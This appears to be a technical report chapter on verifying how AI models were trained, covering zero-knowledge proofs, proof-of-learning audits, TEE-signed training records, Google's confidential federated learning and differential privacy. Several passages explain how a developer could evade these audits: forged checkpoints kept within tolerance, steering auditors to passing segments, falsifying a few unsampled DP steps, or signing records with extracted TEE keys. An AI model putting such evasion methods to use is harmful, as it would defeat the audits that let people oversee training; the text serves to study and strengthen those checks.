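Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and for the four smaller models the proof is 17 to 20 megabytes. The developer commits to the weights once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Softmax takes more than half of the proving time, so the number of weights affects proving time less than one might expect. Qwen2.5 is the largest of the four smaller models, but it has fewer attention heads than OPT and therefore fewer attention scores to process.

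One text of 512 tokens is a small test. If the hospital wanted to use 500 such texts and the developer proved each separately, the proofs would take six to eight hours for the smaller models and about 18 hours for the largest.

These times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, then added up the times according to how often each model uses that operation. For the comparison across model sizes, they also estimated some times from measurements at other sizes. They write that their prototype connects the operations into one complete proof and hides the secret values, but they report no timing for a complete proof of a real model. zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is a reason for caution about these estimates, though differences in hardware and text length could explain some of the gap. Liang and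 colleagues also had the GPU to themselves for these timings. When others were using it, the same work took up to 70 times as long.

The proof also concerns a rounded copy of the weights, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while developers usually run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding should have little effect on a loss difference as large as 0.3, but it could change the result for a model close to the acceptance limit. The developer would also have to show that the rounded copy came from the model it sells. Cryptographers are working on proofs that tolerate small numerical errors, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Such proofs could eventually reduce the rounding problem.

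### Why a test cannot show that data were absent

A zkLLMPoT proof contains no information about the training data except what the test result implies. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of a model's "safety, provenance, or fitness for a particular use". The proof would still be valid if the developer had trained on the records of patients who objected.

The hospital could use those patients' records as test texts and look for suspiciously low loss. A low loss is some evidence that the model was trained on a record, but it may only mean that the record resembles many others. A high loss is even weaker evidence that it was not, because models do not memorise everything they are trained on.

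Better tests would not solve this problem, because different data can produce exactly the same model. A program that fits a straight line to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) finds *y* = 2*x*. If it also uses the point (3, 6), it finds the same line, so examining the line cannot reveal whether the third point was in the data. Tests of a large model's finished weights have the same limitation.

Evidence that a model was not trained on certain data has to come from the training process. Allen and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system with two stages. The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the committed data, such as the number of records belonging to patients on the objection list. If that number is zero, the developer has shown that it followed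 the rule in that run. According to Liang and colleagues, the first stage takes 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million weights.

Even this proof depends on what the developer declared. A search for exact matches would miss a forbidden record if someone changed a single letter of it before the developer committed to the data. If the run started from an existing model, that model may have already learned from the forbidden records. The proof also covers only the run the developer chose to prove, not undeclared runs elsewhere. If proving every step is impractical, the developer can instead keep detailed records and let an auditor re-run parts of the training, but the auditor has to see the data and weights that a ZKP would have hidden.

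## Checking a training run from its records: proof-of-learning and attested training

Anyone who has the weights from before a training step, the data used in it and the program can repeat the step and compare results. An auditor can therefore check parts of a run from the developer's records, with far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof needs. Alternatively, the developer can train inside a TEE, which signs a record of what went into the run and what came out.

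### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove that it did the training, for example in a dispute with someone who stole the weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and logs its settings, the order in which it used the data, and a hash of each batch. It signs the log and can timestamp it, so that nobody else can claim to have published it first. The auditor then checks this record in four steps.

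1. It checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from a model with a valid log of its own.
2. It chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. It obtains the data for those segments and compares them with the logged hashes.
4. It loads the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Without the first check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the log of those steps as the record of the whole run. In tests on two image models, the check detected that the weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one and a single step for the other.

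### The chance of catching a false segment

Suppose a fine-tuning run has 200 steps, the developer has falsified ten of them, and the auditor picks ten steps at random to check. The first pick is honest with probability 190/200, the next with probability 189/199, and so on down to 181/191. Multiplying these gives a 0.5915 probability that all ten are honest, so the auditor has a 40.85% chance of finding a false step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also gives the chances if five steps are false (22.83%) or only one is (5%). For a 95% chance of finding a false step, the auditor would have to pick 51 steps if ten were false, and 190 if only one was.

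In a long run, if a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor samples *k* of them, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

If 5% of segments are false, checking 59 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. Sampling therefore requires few checks when cheating is widespread. But 59 samples would find a single false segment among ten thousand only 0.6% of the time. This gap is serious because, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out, a developer needs only a few data points to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

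Jia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a forgery by checking the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since forged logs often contain sudden jumps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a forger who knows this rule can steer the auditor towards segments that will pass.

In a method proposed by Xia and colleagues, the developer records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, then seals the log. Once the log is sealed, the auditor draws a random sample of steps, taking extra ones from those with unusual values. This helped against some kinds of cheating. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the group with unusual values contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), but only 1 of 15 steps where the developer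 had skipped the update.

On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests compared with purely random sampling. When none of the skipped updates looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used what they knew about which steps were false to set the sample sizes.

### What the auditor has to see

To repeat a segment, the auditor needs readable weights, the training program and the data for that segment. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer can publish only hashes of the data at first, then reveal the data for the segments the auditor chooses. This protects less of the data when training goes through it many times. They trained their image models for 200 passes of 390 steps each. By their formula, an auditor who checked one 12-step segment per pass would see about 3% of the data each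 time, but 99.8% of it by the end.

Large language models usually see most of their data only once or a few times, so a small sample of segments would expose less of it. The weights are harder to protect, because the auditor needs a readable copy of a checkpoint, and one from late in the run may be almost as valuable as the finished model. If the hospital itself audited the developer, it would get the weights the developer wanted to keep from it. The two would need an outside auditor whom both trusted, or an isolated computer on which the auditor could repeat the segments without taking away the weights or data.

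### Why the same program gives different weights

Even an honest developer's checkpoints may not match the auditor's exactly, because computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

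Different models of GPU can get different results from the same calculation, partly because they split long sums differently among their thousands of parallel units. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Two chips can also produce different random numbers from the same starting value, or seed.

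Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences between runs grow. Jia and colleagues repeated the full training of an image model from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The new final weights were 95.5% as far from the original run's final weights as those of an independently trained model. When they restarted from the logged weights at every step, the figure was only 0.1%. The auditor therefore has to compare short segments and accept small differences.

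Someone who has a finished model but no genuine log can exploit that tolerance by inventing checkpoints and trying to keep every error below the limit. A tighter limit stops more forgeries but may reject honest developers. Fang and colleagues found that earlier published forgeries either could not be reproduced or worked only with loose settings. They then built forgeries that needed less computation and worked across a range of settings. They concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better theory of how training behaves and how hardware noise affects it.

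Newer systems set the tolerance more carefully. In *SciCheck* (2026), the auditor repeats segments of its own honest run and sets the tolerance a margin above the largest error it finds. The auditor divides each error by the distance the weights moved when it repeated the segment, which makes it harder for a forger to pass by inventing checkpoints that barely differ from one another. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation in a neural network, and narrows a dispute to a single operation that someone can check with little computation.

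### Proof-of-training-data

An auditor may care more about which data the developer used than about how much work it did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a check for this called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor applies two tests that need little or no retraining.

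The first prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to reach a model it already has. The developer hashes every record, combines the hashes with a number of its own, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later changes one character of one record, the seed changes completely, and the real checkpoints no longer fit the data order the new seed produces.

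The other test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If the developer used certain records between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, as logged, the model's predictions for those records should improve sharply at the fifth. Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. By examining 1% of the data, they could detect invented checkpoints and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out. The tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

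Neither test reveals data that the developer never declared, because the auditor cannot ask about records it does not know exist. Repeating a segment can expose such data, but would probably miss a modest amount spread over a few segments. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, which generates its training data during the run. This is a large limitation now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training language models.

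### Making results match exactly

No tolerance would be needed if the auditor's results matched the developer's exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The developer calculates at higher precision and rounds the results after each layer. This usually removes the differences between GPUs, but a value close to a rounding boundary may round up on one GPU and down on another. The developer logs the rounding direction in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

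The auditor then repeats the whole run and compares hashes. Both parties arrange their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole run. If the two final hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes for each half of the run and keep halving the part that contains the first difference. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds are enough to find the segment where they first disagree, and a judge has to repeat only that segment.

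For models with 23 million and 117 million weights, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor needed at most a few dozen of the logged decisions at each step, but nobody could predict which ones.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn extended exact checking to a complete pretraining run with OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model released in September 2026. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, which makes it somewhat slower, and feeds in the same data in the same order however many machines take part. Anyone can therefore repeat a step of the run on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and expect an identical result.

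Gensyn wants many people to check different steps, because no volunteer could repeat the whole run. Enough volunteers could find even a single false step, which a small sample of steps would almost certainly miss. But they can do this only because Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The hospital could not publish its patients' records, and the developer of a commercial model would not release its checkpoints.

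Exact matching is easier if the auditor can use the same hardware and software as the developer. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. Each checkpoint had to contain everything that affected the next step, including the random number generator's state and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust its updates. For auditors without the same GPUs, *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips on a CPU.

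### A signed record instead of a re-run

An auditor who trusts the hardware doesn't have to repeat any of the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the company Mithril Security. The server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) already records the software the server loads. In AICert, it also links hashes of the training code and data to a hash of the resulting weights in a signed certificate. The two organisations liken this certificate to a manufacturer's bill of materials.

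AICert covered only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's cloud, and no outsider had audited it. The announcement is also inconsistent about what a certificate establishes. It suggests that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later says the project had not addressed how to detect poisoned data or models. A certificate can show that a developer used a particular file, but someone still has to check the file for poisoning.

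Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, present a fuller system that runs on an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100. A program inside the TEE hashes the inputs, carries out the task and hashes the outputs. The processor then signs these hashes together with the program's measurement, and the record includes the GPU's attestation. The auditor sees no weights or data. The system can produce records for

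- preparing a dataset, or calculating statistics about it
- training a model from scratch
- fine-tuning a model, or compressing it
- testing a model on a benchmark
- answering a single question or holding a whole conversation.

Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's operator can alter during training. Hashing the dataset once at the start would not reveal a later change, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. Because training reads records in random order, PAL\*M combines the hashes by multiplying them and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

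If the prime is 11 and three records have hashes of 3, 5 and 4, the product is 60, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Reading the records in another order gives the same remainder. If the operator replaces the record whose hash is 5 with one whose hash is 6, the product becomes 72 and the remainder becomes 6. The program also includes each record's position number in its hash, so the operator cannot answer a request for record 7 with record 12.

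The extra time depends mainly on how much other work the computer does for each record. In these tests, the datasets for the first three tasks and the last task stayed on disk.

| Task | Time in a TEE without a record | Time with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
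| A 50-question session with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| The single-question test with Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Calculating statistics about a large book dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |

Hashing the model took most of the added time in the single-question test. These figures exclude the TEE's own overhead, which added 10 to 13% to most training steps in the Blackwell benchmark. All the tests used one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, including what happens when one of the machines is dishonest.

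### From the dataset to the fine-tuned model

Each record covers one task, but records can form a chain if the output hash of one appears as an input hash in the next. Suppose the hospital removes the data of patients who objected, signs the remaining dataset and gives it to the developer.

| Record | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's signature | None | Dataset A |
| Preparation | Dataset A | Training set B |
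| Fine-tuning | Training set B, base model C, settings | Model D |
| Evaluation | Model D, test questions | Score |
| Use | Model D, a patient's scan | Diagnosis |

An auditor can follow the hashes from a diagnosis back through model D and training set B to the dataset that the hospital signed. If the hospital hashed the dataset in the ordinary way and the training program used the order-independent method, PAL\*M can produce an extra record showing that both hashes belong to the same data.

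As with zero-knowledge proofs of training, the weak point is the starting model, here C, which needs its own training record. Most published models lack even a signature. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) notes that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, used its signing option. The paper proposes that publishers sign their models and list the signatures in a public log that nobody can edit. This would show who released a model and whether everyone received the same file, but not how the publisher trained it.

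Developers could also avoid relying on a chip maker by linking cryptographic proofs in a chain. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found that researchers had built proofs for separate stages of the pipeline, but that nobody had yet joined them all the way from raw data to a model's answer.

### Choosing between a re-run and a signature

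| | Repeating segments | Signed hardware record |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The auditor's competence and discretion, and a sample the developer cannot predict | The chip maker, the measured program and whoever guards the machine |
| Secrecy | The auditor sees weights, code and some or all of the data | The auditor sees hashes and any results the developer releases |
| Cost | Storage for checkpoints, and computation for each audit | A few percent more time for training, plus the cost of the TEE |
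| Use in a dispute | Can identify the first false step, if the developer kept its log | Anyone can check the signature quickly, but a forged one may look genuine |

The hardware record suits the hospital and the developer better for routine use because neither has to show the other anything. But Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and a developer with a key extracted as in TEE.fail could sign a record of training that never took place. If researchers announced such an attack a year after the run, the signature alone would not show whether the record was genuine.

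A developer could prepare for this by keeping encrypted checkpoints and including their hashes in the signed record. An auditor would normally check only the signature, but would ask to repeat some segments of the training run if the hardware came under suspicion. This would require a lot of storage, and the developer would eventually have to open the checkpoints to someone. If the developer refused, the hospital could treat that as a failed audit, as Srivastava and colleagues propose for a developer who won't answer during a dispute.

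Both methods show where a model came from, but neither stops someone who holds readable weights from retraining them. A hospital employee who copied model D could fine-tune it to answer dangerous requests. A customer who compared the altered model's hash with the developer's record would notice the change, but someone who wanted the altered model would have no reason to check.

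## Enforcing limits on the use of training data: Google's confidential federated learning

A signed training record can show the hospital how a developer used its data, but only afterwards. For data from Android phones, Google limits in advance how the data can be used. Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it, and only a program that Google has already made public can get the key to decrypt it. Google uses this system, called confidential federated learning, to train language models for its keyboard app, Gboard.

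### What ordinary federated learning leaves open

In ordinary federated learning, the server can sometimes work out participants' records from the model changes they send. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model that uses two test results to predict whether a patient will return within a month. One patient has results of 2 and 5 and did return, which counts as 1, but the model gave this a probability of 0.7, so the error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.

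The gradient is the list of corrections that training makes to the weights. For this kind of model, the correction to each test result's weight is the error multiplied by that result, which gives −0.6 and −1.5. The correction to the constant term is the error itself, −0.3. A server that receives all three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the test results, 2 and 5.

Updates based on many records are harder to decode. But Eichner, Ramage and colleagues warn in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that a dishonest server could still learn a lot about one participant by inspecting each update before adding it to the others.

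Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total of the participants' updates. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two hospitals have updates of 5 and 8 and share the number 40, one sends 45 and the other sends −32. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 13, because the two masks, +40 and −40, cancel. Real systems use remainders, as in secret sharing, so that a masked number gives no hint of the original.

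The server can still invent participants. If it made up the hospital that sent 8, it can subtract 8 from the total and read the real hospital's update. It can also ignore some participants or plant a backdoor in the model. Bottoni and colleagues add signatures that let participants check the sum, but a correct sum can still reveal a rare patient.

Differential privacy (DP) addresses that problem by adding noise, but participants then have to trust the server to add it. They could each add noise before sending their updates, but the total would contain much more noise than necessary.

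### A policy attached to the data

Google's solution is to move the training from phones into TEEs in its data centres. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that trains Gboard's models.

1. Google writes an access policy. This contains the training program and the measurements of the software that may run it. Google publishes the policy in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
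2. A phone downloads an encryption key from a key service, which runs in its own TEE. The phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, attaches the policy so that nobody can swap it for another, and uploads both. It can then go offline.
4. Google starts the training software in another TEE. The key service checks the attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the policy.
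5. The training software runs the program in the policy and refuses to run any other. It can share the work with further TEEs after checking their attestations.
6. Google receives only what the program releases, such as a finished model.

The key service plays the same role for data as the Weight Custody Manifest's key broker plays for weights. The log prevents Google from secretly giving some phones a weaker policy than others. Outsiders can also rebuild the key service and the training software from their published source code and compare the hashes, which they could not do for WhatsApp's Private Processing.

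Phones in Google's new system upload their data in encrypted form, rather than uploading updates calculated from it as in ordinary federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presents this as a way for devices to limit what a server does with their data. But someone who breaks the TEE may obtain what people typed.

The system uses AMD and Intel TEEs of the kinds that TEE.fail attacked, in buildings that Google controls. Eichner and colleagues put physical attacks out of scope, as well as side channels, which are clues such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use. They argue that a breach would require both a hardware failure and someone in a position to exploit it. Needing both gives some protection against a rogue employee, but less against Google itself.

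Google has since built a system that depends less on the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends its data in a single message, whereas earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, so no individual's data appear in readable form, even inside the TEE. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's safety features work. It suits totals and other simple statistics, and Google is still exploring which other computations it could support.

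### Budgets for repeated use

Noise gives little protection if the developer can run the same program repeatedly. If the noise typically changes the answer by 10, the average of 100 runs with fresh noise will typically be off by only 1.

Google's key service therefore also keeps a ledger of how programs have used the data. A program can release a result only if the ledger records the release at the same moment. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service stores the ledger and the keys together in protected memory, with copies on several machines. An operator who wiped the ledger to reset a budget would therefore destroy the keys too.

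A training program that crashes is not allowed to restart from a point before its last model release. For example, if it releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205. Restarting from an earlier round would let it release the round-200 model again with different noise, which would give Google extra information about the data.

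Keys also expire, after which nobody should be able to read the data. With a 30-day limit, a developer that spends six days collecting uploads has 24 days left to train. The weakness of this limit is that Google, as the operator, controls the clock. Setting it far back would mean that new keys had already expired, so phones would stop uploading, while setting it far ahead would make the service erase keys that are still needed. Google therefore has a reason to keep the clock accurate, although it would have less to lose by slowing the clock once it had finished collecting data. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify that data expire on time.

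### What differential privacy guarantees

DP compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. Adding or removing one record can therefore raise the probability of any result to at most *e*ᵋ times what it was, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

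With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. If a model trained without a patient's record had a 10% chance of giving an answer that harmed the patient, including the record could raise this to at most 27.2%, plus δ. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can infer from the model. Ignoring δ, an attacker who was 50% sure that the patient's record was in the training set could become at most 73% sure. One who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the attacker who started at 50% could reach 99.97%, so the guarantee by itself would provide very little protection.

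Differential privacy still allows a model to learn facts about people in general. If a model learns that smoking causes cancer, it can infer that a particular smoker is at risk without having seen that person's data.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) distinguishes between protecting single examples and protecting users. If ε is 1 for each message and someone contributes 20 messages, the combined limit for that person can be as high as 20. In the system Cheu and colleagues describe, each upload counts as one record, so a person's protection depends on how often their phone uploads.

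### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with DP is to clip each record's gradient and then add noise to the total. Clipping shortens a gradient *g* if its length is greater than a limit *C*:

clipped *g* = *g* × min(1, *C* / length of *g*).

Suppose *C* is 1 and two patients' gradients are (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has a length of 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has a length of 0.5, so it stays the same. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). The program then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to each number in the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. If σ is 1 and the draws are −0.4 and 0.7, the noisy sum is (0.5, 1.9). The program divides this by two to get an average, which it uses to update the weights.

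The noise has hidden the true average, which was (0.45, 0.6). With 6,500 patients instead of two, noise of the same size would change the average by only about 0.00015. DP therefore reduces accuracy much less when the group is large. Each training step causes some privacy loss, so the program also has to add up that loss over the whole run.

A TEE cannot replace this noise, because it protects the data only during training, and the finished weights have to leave it before phones can use the model. *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI* (Amin, Critides and colleagues) describes how someone might then prompt a model to reproduce its training data, or infer that a particular person's data were in the training set. DP limits both kinds of leak, whether the attacker has the weights or only sees the model's answers. Google still needs the TEE, because DP does not hide the records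 during training.

### What Google has deployed

Google's first published use of the system was finding new words for Gboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The privacy limit was ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, so one device's data could at most triple the probability of a result. The previous method took weeks and, against a server that inspected individual uploads, guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day, which allows the probability to change by a factor of about 22,000.

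Google later used the system to find out what people record with its Recorder app. A language model with 4 billion parameters sorted transcripts into topics inside a TEE, and Google saw only noisy totals. The analysis used an existing model, so it did not test whether the system could train one.

Daly and colleagues report on training Gboard's own language models, which have up to 10 million parameters.

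| | Previous system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Data for a Japanese model | 8.5 million devices over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads in about six days |
| Most times one device took part in 5,000 rounds, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Time to train an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss of the English model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

Much of the privacy gain comes from better scheduling. The previous system could use a phone only while it was charging and on Wi-Fi, so some phones took part often and others never did. The new system collects all the uploads before training and can use them evenly. One English test ran 5,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads per round, which required 32.5 million contributions. Because 11.8 million uploads were available, no phone had to contribute more than three times. The previous system would have needed nearly twice as much noise to reach the same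 level of privacy.

In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. This is Google's own evidence, but it comes from a working product.

The experiments ran on as few as 14 machines. Larger models would probably need GPUs inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. DP itself can work at a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* describes a model with a billion parameters, 100 times as many as the largest Gboard model trained this way.

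### Weak budgets and lost accuracy

Google reports privacy loss as zCDP, a measure that makes it easier to add up the loss over many training steps. A standard formula converts a zCDP of ρ into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

If δ is one in ten billion, the previous English model's 0.641 becomes an ε of about 8.3, and the new model's 0.215 becomes 4.7. The 0.215 is a real improvement, especially compared with the 0.81 that Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reported for an earlier Gboard model. But an ε of 4.7 would still allow an attacker to go from 50% to 99% certainty that someone's data were in the training set. Known attacks usually achieve much less than the limit allows, but users then have to rely on those attacks being weak as well as on the guarantee. The limit also covers only one model, and a user whose phone contributes to several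 models loses some privacy each time.

Stronger limits can have substantial drawbacks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 images at several levels of privacy.

| Privacy limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.38% |
| ε = 8 | 72.23% |
| ε = 4 | 65.80% |
| ε = 2 | 53.48% |

Google could avoid a visible loss of accuracy because millions of people contributed similar data. A hospital with a few thousand patients would need more noise relative to the amount of data it has. Its model might lose the most accuracy on rare diseases, since differential privacy is designed to hide patterns that depend on only a few records.

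Starting from a model trained on public data can help a great deal. *Confidential-DPproof* reached 91% on the same images this way, with an ε of only 0.55. The hospital could similarly adapt a public medical model, but DP would then protect only its own patients, not the people whose data was used to train the original model.

### Certifying private training on older GPUs

A company that promises DP has a reason to cheat, because less noise usually makes a better model. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis that found part of Apple's DP software running with the protection switched off. Zero-knowledge proofs of private training are slow. Training inside a TEE is faster, but many GPUs still in use do not support it.

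Ge and colleagues combine an ordinary GPU with a TEE on the server's main processor. The GPU calculates the gradients, clips them and sends their average to the TEE. The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights, generates the noise and updates the model. It also checks the GPU's work in two ways.

- At every step, it checks that the average gradient is no longer than the clipping limit, since an average of clipped gradients cannot exceed it.
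- At randomly chosen steps, usually 10% of them, it repeats the GPU's calculation. It makes this choice only after the GPU has submitted its answer, so the company cannot cheat only on steps it knows will escape a check.

The processor and the GPU round numbers differently, so the TEE accepts small differences. However, it adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total becomes too large. It issues a certificate only after all the checks pass.

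Checking 10% of steps made fine-tuning several small language models take 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long. For the image classifier, checking only 2 to 5% of steps added 13 to 31% to the training time, because each check took much longer.

The certificate is weaker than a proof that the company followed the procedure throughout. A company that falsified 50 steps would have a 99.5% chance of being caught, but the chance falls to 41% if it falsified only five. Ge and colleagues found that 50 false steps aimed at improving the model raised its score by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They also found no measurable increase in leakage in their tests.

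Someone who wanted to expose a particular patient could do much more damage. If *N* is the number of records and the company falsifies *M* of *T* steps, Ge and colleagues estimate that ε could grow in the worst case by a factor of

√(1 + (*M*/*T*)(4*N*² − 1)).

For 1,000 records and five false steps out of 5,000, this factor is about 63, so a promised ε of 2 could become 126. Ge and colleagues argue that a company interested only in accuracy would have no reason to do this. The hospital might not want to rely on that argument if it also worried about a malicious employee.

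This system also does not hide records from the company, because the ordinary GPU can only process them in readable form. The company could train a second model without noise and keep it, and the certificate would cover only the model that the TEE released. The system therefore suits a hospital that already trusts the company with its data and wants evidence about the model that the company will publish.

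### Whether weights are still personal data

A model's weights may be personal data under European data protection law if someone could identify a patient from them. Otherwise, the law treats the weights as anonymous and does not restrict their use. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on how to decide. The proposed test is whether someone could infer something about a person from the model that they could not have inferred if the model had not been trained on that person's records. DP rests on a similar comparison.

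*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test, a membership inference attack on the training records, is poor evidence of anonymity. An attack that succeeds more often than chance would explain shows that the model leaks, but a failed attack could mean either that the model is safe or that the attack was too weak.

Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the hospital runs it on 1,000 training records, it should expect one flag by chance even if the model leaks nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test could therefore correctly identify two or three patients without giving the hospital a clear reason to worry. Yet under the guidelines, the model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every patient.

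The hospital can learn more from a test if it knows what the test can detect. One way to find out is to train a trial model to memorise certain records, then count how many of them the test finds. Brännvall and colleagues want regulators to expect such validation, and test reports to include results for the most vulnerable records as well as an average.

Even a good test covers only the attacks that exist when someone runs it, and a developer cannot recall released weights when a better attack appears. A patient might also withdraw consent after the release, which raises the separate problem of removing their influence from the model. If the hospital has deleted the training data by then, it cannot repeat the test for that patient.

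DP is stronger evidence because its limit also applies to future attacks, if the developer implemented it correctly. But Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said what value of ε is low enough for a model to count as anonymous. The hospital could therefore have a model that withstood every known attack and had a valid certificate for ε = 4.7, and still not know whether it could legally publish the weights as anonymous.

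### Who writes the policy

Google's phones check that an access policy is in the public log, but not whether it protects their owners. Daly and colleagues explain their system with a sample program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a total. The program is meant to show developers how to write their own, and would be unsafe for real data because it does not limit how much one phone can add to the total. A phone that contributed 1,000 would stand out. If Google published a policy containing such a program, the system would enforce it as it would a good one. Eichner and colleagues accept that a policy's author could be careless or malicious, and rely on users and auditors to notice.

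For some uses, the policy also does not specify what Google is asking about the data. In the Recorder system, Google supplies the language model and its instructions when the program runs, and the policy specifies neither. Google could change the instructions from sorting recordings by topic to sorting them by political opinion without changing the policy. DP would still limit what Google learned about any one upload, but not what it learned about users as a group. There is no sign that Google has done this, but users who agreed to one purpose would have no technical protection against their data being used for another.

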